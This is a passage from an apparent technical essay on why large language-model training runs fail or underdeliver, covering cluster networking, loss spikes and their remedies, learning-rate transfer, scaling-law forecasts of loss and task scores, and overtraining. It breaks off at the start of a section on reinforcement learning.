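Slow connections are a more plausible part of the explanation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other sites more than 10 miles away, and that ageing network equipment made the problem worse. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on all three sites together, according to *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜), a Chinese account of the same report. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and SpaceX didn't respond to its questions.

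Light in a glass fibre covers 10 miles in about 80 microseconds, a delay that hardly matters if the sites exchange gradients once per step. But it matters a lot if chips at different sites have to work together within each layer, which is why the K2 team kept such exchanges among the eight chips of a single server. Limited link capacity would slow training in either case, because every step moves an enormous amount of data.

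The 11% may also understate how efficiently xAI trains. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish summary of The Information's article, explains that clusters stand partly idle while researchers study results and decide what to do next. If the memo's average includes those idle chips, xAI's large runs were more efficient than 11%. RL would also lower the average, because its utilisation is lower. Meta's published 38 to 43% for Llama 3 describes a single, carefully tuned pretraining run, so some of the gap between xAI and its rivals may come from comparing a fleet-wide average with a flagship run. A factor of 3.6 is better read as an upper estimate of what xAI lost.

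The chips kept their value even though the site was poor for training. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, as Constantin reports. Anthropic planned to use it mainly to serve users, which doesn't require hundreds of thousands of chips to work in sync. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Renting out the site was a very good business, but it left xAI with fewer chips for its own models.

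### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Hardware problems reportedly kept DeepSeek from training R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and R2 missed its planned launch in May.

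DeepSeek has not published logs of these attempts, so the cause is uncertain. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower chip-to-chip connections and came with weaker software. Any of these problems could stop a run. DeepSeek's inexperience with the chips could too, since it had spent years tuning its code for Nvidia's.

Huawei's own results suggest that its Ascend chips can handle large-scale training. In April 2025, the company reported that it had used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, DeepSeek's problem was probably the difficulty of moving to unfamiliar hardware, which more time and better software could solve.

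## Experiments on making large runs stable and predictable

Training logs record when the loss spiked and how engineers got past the spike, but rarely why it happened. Nobody repeats a run that costs millions of dollars just to test one changed setting. Researchers can run such tests on small models, and have used them to identify several causes of instability and some remedies that need little extra compute. Developers use similar tests to choose the settings of a large run before they launch it.

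### When a step is too long

Most explanations of spikes start from a simple calculation. Suppose that near its lowest point the loss rises as λx²/2, where x is a parameter's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature, a measure of how steep the valley's sides are. The gradient is then λx, and a step with learning rate η changes x to:

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the bottom shrinks with every step if λ is below 2/η and grows if λ is above it, because each step then overshoots and lands further away. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 21, the distance grows by 10% per step, and after 20 steps the loss is 45 times as high.

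Such an excursion can end on its own because the curvature of a real model's loss varies from place to place. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and a threshold of 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the parameters then settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01. According to the paper, whether the spikes in large pretraining runs arise this way is still an open question.

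### Two problems with Adam

Adam, the most common optimizer, complicates this picture because it adjusts the length of its own steps. For each parameter it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g:

new v = β2 × old v + (1 − β2) × g²

It then divides the step by the square root of v. The setting β2 determines how quickly a gradient's weight in the average decays. At 0.999, the weight halves after about 700 steps, and at 0.95 after about 14.

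*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this memory causes spikes. As a model learns, its gradients shrink and v shrinks with them, so Adam multiplies the gradients by a larger factor. Eventually the steps cross the stability threshold and the gradients start to grow again. A larger v would now shorten the steps, but the new gradients are still much smaller than the old ones in the average, so v keeps falling. The instability builds until the gradients are large enough to dominate the average.

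They first showed this on the loss θ²/2, which has the same curvature everywhere, so changes in curvature can't be the cause. With β2 at 0.99, the run crossed the threshold at step 782, but v didn't start rising until step 845. With β2 at 0.5 and less momentum (averaging of recent gradients), v kept pace and the run only oscillated.

The same pattern appeared in transformers. A model with about 10 million parameters, trained on a synthetic reasoning task with β2 at 0.999, had seven loss spikes. Bai and colleagues measured the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, and found that it stayed above the threshold for three steps in a row at every spike. Their test for a given step also uses the curvature at the next step, so it is better at confirming the cause of a spike than at warning of one. A model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had several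 spikes with β2 at 0.999 and fewer at lower values.

*COPUS* (2026) offers a similar explanation for spikes that occurred when its training program increased the batch size during a run. The learning rate rose immediately, while v still reflected the earlier gradients.

However, lowering β2 doesn't eliminate spikes in large runs. The K2 team set it to 0.95 for all six of its newer models, according to *K2-Horizon*, but the flagship still needed 40 rollbacks. Bai and colleagues proved their result only for a single parameter, and they expect the loss landscape and Adam's memory to cause spikes together in large models.

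Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied a slower failure that they call a time bomb, in which the loss looks normal for most of the run, then rises and never recovers. They trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters and traced the failure to the output layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, at least in exact arithmetic.

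Adam makes the logits drift together in this way. The gradients of the output layer sum to zero over the vocabulary, so on their own they would not change the average logit. But Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens. The updates therefore no longer sum to zero, and the average can move steadily in one direction.

The drift becomes harmful when the computer rounds the logits. Most large runs do their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can store only whole numbers. Suppose two tokens have logits of 3 and 2.5, which makes the first 1.65 times as likely as the second. If drift adds 200 to both, the computer rounds 202.5 down to 202, and the first token becomes 2.7 times as likely.

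Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount the Chinchilla law recommends. The models that stored and computed the layer in BF16 failed first. Those that computed in BF16 but stored the weights in 32 bits failed later, and those that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable in all five repetitions. The logits grew in every case, so growth alone did not cause the failures. The evidence is convincing for these models, but they were trained with a peak learning rate of 0.1, over 100 times the highest in K2-Horizon, and without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and delays this failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to large models with normal settings.

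The two studies are compatible because they explain different failures. Bai and colleagues explain sudden spikes from which a run can recover, and their simplest example doesn't depend on rounding. Chen and colleagues explain a slow decline that ends the run, which they observed with β2 at 0.95. Both trace the problem to Adam's division by the square root of v, because v adapts too slowly in the first case and affects tokens unequally in the second.

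Chen and colleagues also tried Google's remedy from PaLM, which was to skip the batches that set off a spike. In their small models, this only delayed the next spike by a few steps, which suggests that the model was already unstable before it reached those batches.

### Keeping the logits small

Attention layers have logits too. The layer computes two lists of numbers from each token, a query and a key. The logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, and a softmax turns these logits into weights. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When the logits become very large, each token therefore puts nearly all its weight on one other, and the layer almost stops learning.

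In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested QK-norm, a technique that rescales every query and key to a standard size before they are multiplied. Without it, the highest learning rate at which a model could train stably fell as the model grew. Models that used QK-norm trained successfully over a thousandfold range of learning rates, and one with 1.2 billion parameters did so at a rate of 0.3. A badly chosen rate still harmed larger models more, so the choice remains important.

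For the output layer, the usual remedy is z-loss, a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

penalty = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits. With z-loss, a drift of 1 in all the logits adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. A drift of 200 adds about 4, roughly twice the loss of a good model, so training pushes the logits back long before they drift that far. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, z-loss eliminated a divergence that appeared late in training in models without weight decay. Chen and colleagues found that z-loss also prevented their time bombs, as did subtracting the average drift after every step. Computing the output layer in 32 bits also works, but it is much slower.

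Chen and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to replace Adam, only in the output layer, with a simpler optimizer that doesn't rescale each parameter's update separately. They tested it on models with 404 million parameters at seven learning rates. At the highest rate, every version with Adam in the output layer failed, even with extra tuning and other remedies, while their version remained stable.

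Moonshot AI needed a different approach for Kimi K2 because it used the Muon optimizer. Muon reaches a given loss with less data than AdamW but makes attention logits explode more often. In a trial with 9 billion active parameters, the logits quickly exceeded 1,000. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the solution, MuonClip. After each step, MuonClip checks the largest logit, S, of every attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer. If S is above 100, it multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, so the logit falls to 100.

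About 13% of the heads needed clipping at some point in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. In a small test with a stricter limit of 30, clipping barely changed the loss, so it appears to do little harm. But Moonshot AI didn't train a second Kimi K2 without clipping, so the lack of spikes in the full run doesn't prove that clipping prevented them.

*Musec* (2026) reports that MuonClip diverged at a very high learning rate on a small language model, while a rival method, spectral clipping, converged at every threshold tested. Still, the queries and keys seem to be the right place to intervene. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), low-precision arithmetic in attention was causing two runs to collapse. Clipping the queries and keys let both recover, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. A correction inside the softmax, applied at the same point in training, left the losses at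 6.45 and 8.07. The difference is large, though the sample is only two runs.

### Reproducing large-scale trouble in small models

Wortsman and colleagues' most useful finding was that small models trained at high learning rates become unstable in the same ways as large models trained at ordinary rates. Laboratories can therefore study some large-scale failures for very little money. Chen and colleagues used the same method three years later.

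Wortsman and colleagues also used small models to predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention logit at several model sizes and noticed that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-norm. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

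Extrapolating in this way also revealed a problem with a standard setting. Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10^-8, to the square root of v so that it never divides by zero. But gradients shrink as models grow, and the constant shortens the step by about 1% when a typical gradient is 10^-6 and by half when it is 10^-8. At the largest size and learning rate tested, gradients had fallen to about 10^-8, and lowering the constant to 10^-15 improved the loss. A small trial run at an ordinary learning rate would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

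This kind of prediction only works if someone knows what to measure. The 10,000 limit came from watching runs fail, and there is no such limit for an unknown fault. Wortsman and colleagues' success also doesn't extend to sudden spikes, because they studied slow divergence.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

A large model needs a different learning rate from a small one, and developers can't afford to search for it at full size. A method called muP, short for maximal update parametrisation, lets them search with a narrow model and convert the result for a wide one. For most of the weights, the rule is:

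learning rate for the wide model = learning rate for the narrow model × narrow width ÷ wide width

The rule lowers the learning rate as layers get wider because each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, and many of these changes push the output in the same direction. At the same learning rate, a layer with 32 times as many inputs would therefore change its outputs about 32 times as much per step. If the best learning rate is 0.01 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.01 × 256/8,192, or about 0.0003, at a width of 8,192.

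In 2022, "Tensor Programs V" reported tuning training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferring them to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model, which then beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that muP keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as models get wider. In their tests, it didn't lower the loss, make models more tolerant of a wrong learning rate, or remove the need for QK-norm. muP also covers only width. Developers usually add layers too, and in these tests adding layers increased sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width did.

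The K2 team instead fitted a rule to its own small runs, in which the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. For a fixed number of layers, the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so this rule agrees with muP's, but the two differ when models also become deeper. The last two columns below apply each rule, starting from the smallest model's learning rate. All rates are in units of 10^-4.

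| K2-Horizon model | Layers | Width | Rate used | By parameter count | By width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 8.0 | – | – |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 375B flagship | 61 | 6,144 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

For the two deepest models, the width rule alone would have given learning rates 40 to 60% higher than the ones the team used. The comparison is rough because muP also changes a model's initial weights. It also can't show which rate was best, because the team chose its rates using its own rule.

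### Ladders of runs

A scaling ladder is a series of runs of increasing size with the same recipe. The developer fits a curve to the runs' losses and extends it to the planned large run. If that run's final loss is well above the curve, the developer has reason to look for a fault.

The best-known early example is GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the largest of the smaller runs took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That would cost around $3,300 on H100s at the price and utilisation used earlier, a ten-thousandth of the cost of the full run.

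But this was one prediction, and OpenAI published it after it had succeeded. Companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. The result shows that loss can be predictable over a factor of 10,000, but not how often it is.

K2-Horizon is a newer and more open example. The team trained four of its models on the same 22 trillion tokens and scaled their settings together. The largest needed about 8.5 times the compute of the smallest, but their loss curves were nearly identical after the team normalised them to make the sizes comparable. A developer could compare a new run with a shared curve like this early on, without waiting for the final loss.

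The range is much narrower than in OpenAI's example, but one of the four was the 7B model, which needed 43 rollbacks. A run can apparently be very unstable and still end up close to the ladder's prediction.

A ladder also can't reveal a flaw that all its runs share. If the same silent bug makes every model worse, it shifts the whole curve, so the large run would still match the developer's prediction and the team would conclude that everything had worked.

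### Combining improvements

Developers usually improve a recipe before scaling it up. They measure each improvement as a compute multiplier in small runs, then adopt a group of them for the next large run. Moonshot AI's choice of experts for Kimi K2 is typical. The model has 384 experts in each mixture layer and uses 8 of them for each token, a ratio of 48. According to the scaling law fitted in *Kimi K2*, a ratio of 8 would need 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

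If another change had a multiplier of 1.2 and the two helped independently, together they would give 1.69 × 1.2, or about 2. Two changes that correct the same weakness help little more than the better one alone. Wortsman and colleagues saw this kind of overlap among methods for stabilising training. Once a model had QK-norm and z-loss, a longer warmup or muP usually did little to widen the range of learning rates at which it trained stably.

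Testing a change only on small models can mislead, because some changes that help a small model hurt a larger one. Transformers normally divide attention logits by the square root of the dimension of the query vectors, while the full version of muP divides by the dimension itself. When Wortsman and colleagues tested this change on its own, it slightly lowered the loss of their smallest model but raised the loss of their largest.

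Other gains are too noisy to interpret. Before training its flagship model, the K2 team tested whether to halve the batch size. It used three small models with 61 layers each and chose the best of nine learning rates for each setting.

| Width of test model | Change in training loss | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| 640 | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| 768 | −3.4% | −0.4% |

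Validation loss is usually the better guide to what a model has learned because it is measured on text set aside from training. By that measure, the benefit was small and disappeared at one width. The team still halved the flagship's batch, from 67 million to 34 million tokens. That was reasonable, but a mistake could have wasted a great deal of compute. For a balanced run with the flagship's compute, the Chinchilla formula implies that a 0.5% rise in total loss wastes 27% of the compute with the original constants and 34% with the replication's. The differences between the three small models were larger than 0.5%.

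Improvements can also interfere with one another, as they did in Kimi K2. The Muon optimizer reduced the data needed for training but made the attention logits explode. QK-norm, the standard remedy, wasn't available because the model's memory-saving form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Combining Muon with this form of attention therefore required new code to clip individual heads. All the heads in a layer share part of their keys, so the code must leave that part unchanged when it clips one head. Otherwise, it would change every other head in the layer, and the run would probably continue without an error message.

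This explains why the practitioner quoted by Dwarkesh Podcast wanted a disciplined process for combining compute multipliers. Suppose a team adopts ten changes and each has a 5% chance of containing a hidden bug. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The team can't test every combination of changes, because there are 1,024. It can instead train eleven models, one with all ten changes and ten that each leave out one. Chen and colleagues mention that Marin, an open project for training language models, did this with its recipe and found that removing z-loss made the results substantially worse. But this method can't detect a bug that appears only at a larger scale.

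### Why trial runs are worth their cost

Developers therefore also run expensive trials. OpenAI's staff said in their recorded conversation that they ran several very large derisking runs before GPT-4.5. A trial with a tenth of the compute of a $163 million run costs about $16 million. A flaw that raises the reducible loss by 5% would waste $44 million of the full run, so the trial pays for itself if it has at least a 37% chance of catching such a flaw. The true break-even chance is lower, because an undetected flaw may also harm later models that use the same code.

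Spending on this kind of work seems to be very high. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. That would mean OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on those runs. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that other spending went to checking the next large run.

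### What small tests miss

Small tests are usually short as well, and some faults take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues compared two 404-million-parameter models trained with different learning rates. Their losses were almost the same for most of the 96-billion-token run, but then the model with the higher rate began to deteriorate irreversibly. Developers who stopped the test halfway would have approved both settings. Training a small model for a very long time would catch some of these faults at modest cost, but developers would have to do it for each recipe they were considering.

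Other faults depend on the size of the cluster, like the FP16 summing error, or on the particular data, like the torch.sum bug. OpenAI found the torch.sum bug only during the real run, despite its large trial runs, so engineers have to keep looking for faults after a run has started.

AI systems might help with that search, but there is little public evidence that they do. The practitioner in the Dwarkesh Podcast notes doubted that AI would soon fully automate writing kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, because even Nvidia's engineers, who are among the best in the world at this, took a long time to optimise theirs for the company's Blackwell chips. A reader replied that those engineers had probably done most of the work by hand, before capable AI systems were available, in which case their experience is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Checking a kernel's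 speed is also easier than noticing that a training run is slightly worse than it should be.

In a more direct example, Chen and colleagues disclose that they used several AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refine hypotheses, suggest experimental settings, interpret results and write code. The researchers designed and ran all the experiments themselves and checked the AI-written code. AI therefore played some part in explaining a real training fault, though the disclosure doesn't cover which ideas came from the AI systems or how much time they saved. To measure the benefit, a laboratory could plant known bugs in its training code and compare how quickly engineers find them with and without AI.

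## Whether a lower loss brings better performance on tasks

A run can reach the loss its scaling ladder predicted and still produce a disappointing model. GPT-4.5 may be an example, since OpenAI's staff said the scaling law had held for it. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* also puts GPT-4.5's benchmark scores on or above the trend among Meta's Llama 3 models. Most of the text developers use to measure loss has little to do with the work customers want done.

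### A task with ten steps

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% (0.8^10) to 35% (0.9^10).

| Success on each step | Loss per step (−ln p) | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0% |
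| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

The same improvement from 80% to 90% can therefore look very different depending on the test. A test that gives credit for each step shows a steady gain of ten points. Scores on the ten-step task more than triple, and scores on the 100-step task stay close to zero. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, because a model that guesses among four answers gets 25% and may stay there for a long time while its loss falls.

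If each step is a single token, −ln p is the loss on that token. Suppose this loss shrinks like the reducible loss in the Chinchilla law, by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. Ten times the compute then raises the model's success rate from 80% to 86% per step, and from 11% to 21% on the ten-step task. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 90% requires more than 100 times the compute.

The steps in a real task affect one another. A model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and one early misunderstanding can ruin everything after it. So the example is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to any particular score.

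### How often small runs predict task scores

Developers would like to predict task scores from small runs, as they do with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). Scores on the other 28 jumped suddenly, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, changed direction or got steadily worse.

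Small changes in method also changed the results. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure the models' losses on the same text. Lourie and colleagues did this for two web collections used as training data, and which one seemed better for a question-answering test depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study and improved smoothly in another that offered more answer choices.

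A team at Apple had much more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They left out the loss and fitted each score directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the model's accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. The ten-step example leads to the same formula. In that example, −ln of the success rate on the whole task is ten times the loss on one step, and that loss falls as a power of compute. The Apple team chose the formula because it fitted the data, and doesn't claim to know why it works.

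They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They also tried the more usual method of predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. In that comparison, this method's average error was between 4 and 5 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula, because errors in the predicted loss led to larger errors in the predicted score.

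The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and recipe the same, used popular benchmarks, and fitted the formula only to scores at least five points better than guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted every task, including those that small models can't do at all, so their 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for larger models. Scores seem predictable once a model starts to succeed at a task, as long as the data stays the same. This doesn't help developers much in predicting abilities that no model has yet, which are often what they hope to get from a bigger run.

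The Apple predictions also extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7 in compute, which is smaller than the likely gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI went further with GPT-4, using models with a thousandth of the compute to predict the average logarithm of its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But that average hides differences between problems, and performance on some of them got worse as models grew before it improved.

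Newer methods forecast task scores from more information than a single loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard fitted curve. Since the network needs earlier scores from the same run, it should be more useful for monitoring a run than for deciding whether to start one.

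Poorly tuned small runs can also mislead. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law for loss. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, and the share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. A developer who tunes the small models too little may therefore make a bad forecast and then blame the large run for missing it.

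### Rare skills in web text

The loss seems to predict ability fairly well when the pretraining data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this result. There are probably exceptions, since Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models with nearly identical losses could differ substantially in their performance on tasks.

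Loss predicts task performance much less reliably when models are trained on different data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and by their scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They also gave the models worked solutions to the test problems and took measures such as how often a model's top guess matched the next token. A weighted combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests they hadn't used to choose the weights.

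That comparison slightly favors the combination over the loss, because only the combination was fitted to scores on the other tests. The best single measure reached 0.54. The models had also gone through different post-training, which can change how well they predict web text. Still, 0.36 is too low to justify choosing between two developers' reasoning models by their loss on web pages.

Predicting web text helps so little with advanced work because very little of that text is advanced. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one token in a million on the web comes from research mathematics. A run on 10 trillion tokens then contains 10 million tokens of it. If the loss on those tokens fell by a full 1.0, the average loss would fall by only 0.000001, too little to notice. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics would make the run 0.1% longer and provide about a thousand times as much mathematics.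 Getting that much from unfiltered web text would take 10 quadrillion tokens.

Early in training, almost everything a model learns about language also helps with mathematics. Later, more of what it has left to learn is gossip, names and the habits of particular writers. The practitioner who listed ten ways to fail at scaling thinks that better prediction of web text will always help a little with advanced mathematics, but that the gain eventually becomes tiny. A good model often predicts a textbook proof more easily than a stranger's blog, because each line of the proof follows from the ones before it, so the main obstacle is not that people find mathematics hard.

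The Apple team's experiments support this. The team trained its main models on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and the errors it reports imply that the largest of these models solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. It also trained models with 44 different compute budgets only on C4, a collection of web text. These models improved predictably on eight general tests but did no better than chance on code and mathematics, even with 6,000 times as much compute as the smallest run. Over that range, making a quarter of the data code and mathematics improved results on those tasks more than adding compute did.

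Changing the data has limits too. A developer can run out of good mathematical data and may have to generate more with other models or pay experts to write it. Data that closely resemble the tests can raise scores without making the model much better at real work.

Developers can compare training data before a large run using little compute. Patel and colleagues at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training data for a model with 1 billion parameters. Their method was as accurate as testing the small models directly on the tasks, with about 10,000 times less compute. Such comparisons might catch problems like the shortage of code that OpenAI reportedly had for Orion, though those reports are unconfirmed and nobody has published a test at anything like Orion's size.

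### When more pretraining makes the final model worse

Good data and a low loss can still lead to a poor product if the model loses abilities in post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining can make this worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it did over 2% worse on several standard tests. It scored about the same as the copy trained on 1.5 trillion, so the second half of its pretraining had brought no lasting benefit on these tests.

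The cause seems to be that the parameters become more fragile. Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. As training continues, the growing fragility eventually outweighs the improvement in the base model.

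*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the damage more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. By the stability threshold described earlier, a lower rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so a given change to the parameters in fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss more. If the curvature doubles, the same change raises that loss by roughly twice as much.

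In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from fine-tuning suddenly grew when the developers began to lower the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The falling rate can't fully explain the damage, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that longer training made them more fragile. Both teams found that a lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, although Springer and colleagues warn that the model may then learn the new task less well.

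A different optimizer may be a cheaper remedy. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used one that first moves the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. This steers the model towards parameters where small changes raise the loss less. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They then used the method on a newer 1-billion-parameter OLMo model for just 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The model lost 31% less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. Some of the team had also worked on the original overtraining study, so the result needs independent confirmation.

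Before fine-tuning, the small models trained this way had the same loss as the ordinary ones, or slightly higher loss. A developer who chose a recipe by pretraining loss would therefore have rejected the one that gave the better final model.

The largest runs may be safe from this problem if it depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, since a large model near the Chinchilla balance has only about 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's performance began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, had about 2,400 tokens per active parameter but far fewer per total parameter, and nobody has shown which count matters or that overtraining hurt the model. None of the three studies tested reinforcement learning, which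 developers now use for much of their post-training, so the findings may not apply there.

### Telling a spoiled run from a sound one

A developer with full access to a disappointing model can use these findings to narrow down the cause.

| What the developer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The loss is well above the prediction | A bug or poor recipe, or a bad forecast |
| The loss is suspiciously low, but the model writes poor text | A causal leak |
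| The loss is as predicted, but the model predicts code or mathematics poorly | Data too far from the intended work |
| The base model does well on tasks, but the fine-tuned model does not | Poor post-training, or a fragile base model |
| Loss and task scores are both as predicted | Expectations or price were too high |

The categories can overlap. For example, if SemiAnalysis is right that Behemoth's design harmed its reasoning over long texts, the fault may have barely changed the average loss, and the run would have looked sound in the first row. Engineers need to test particular skills during the run to catch such a fault.

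Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than the ones in dispute. The Apple team's largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run, and the overtraining studies relied mainly on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a model with 67 billion parameters whose performance its developers predicted from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but also many predictions that failed when the training recipe changed. Developers can't tell from small experiments alone whether a prediction will hold, so they have to train larger models to find out.

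## Why reinforcement learning runs stop paying off

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning (RL). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its first, o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. RL scores the model on whole tasks, which are closer to what customers want than predicting the next word of a web page. But each score contains very little information, and the model can stop improving no matter how long the run continues.

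### What one attempt teaches

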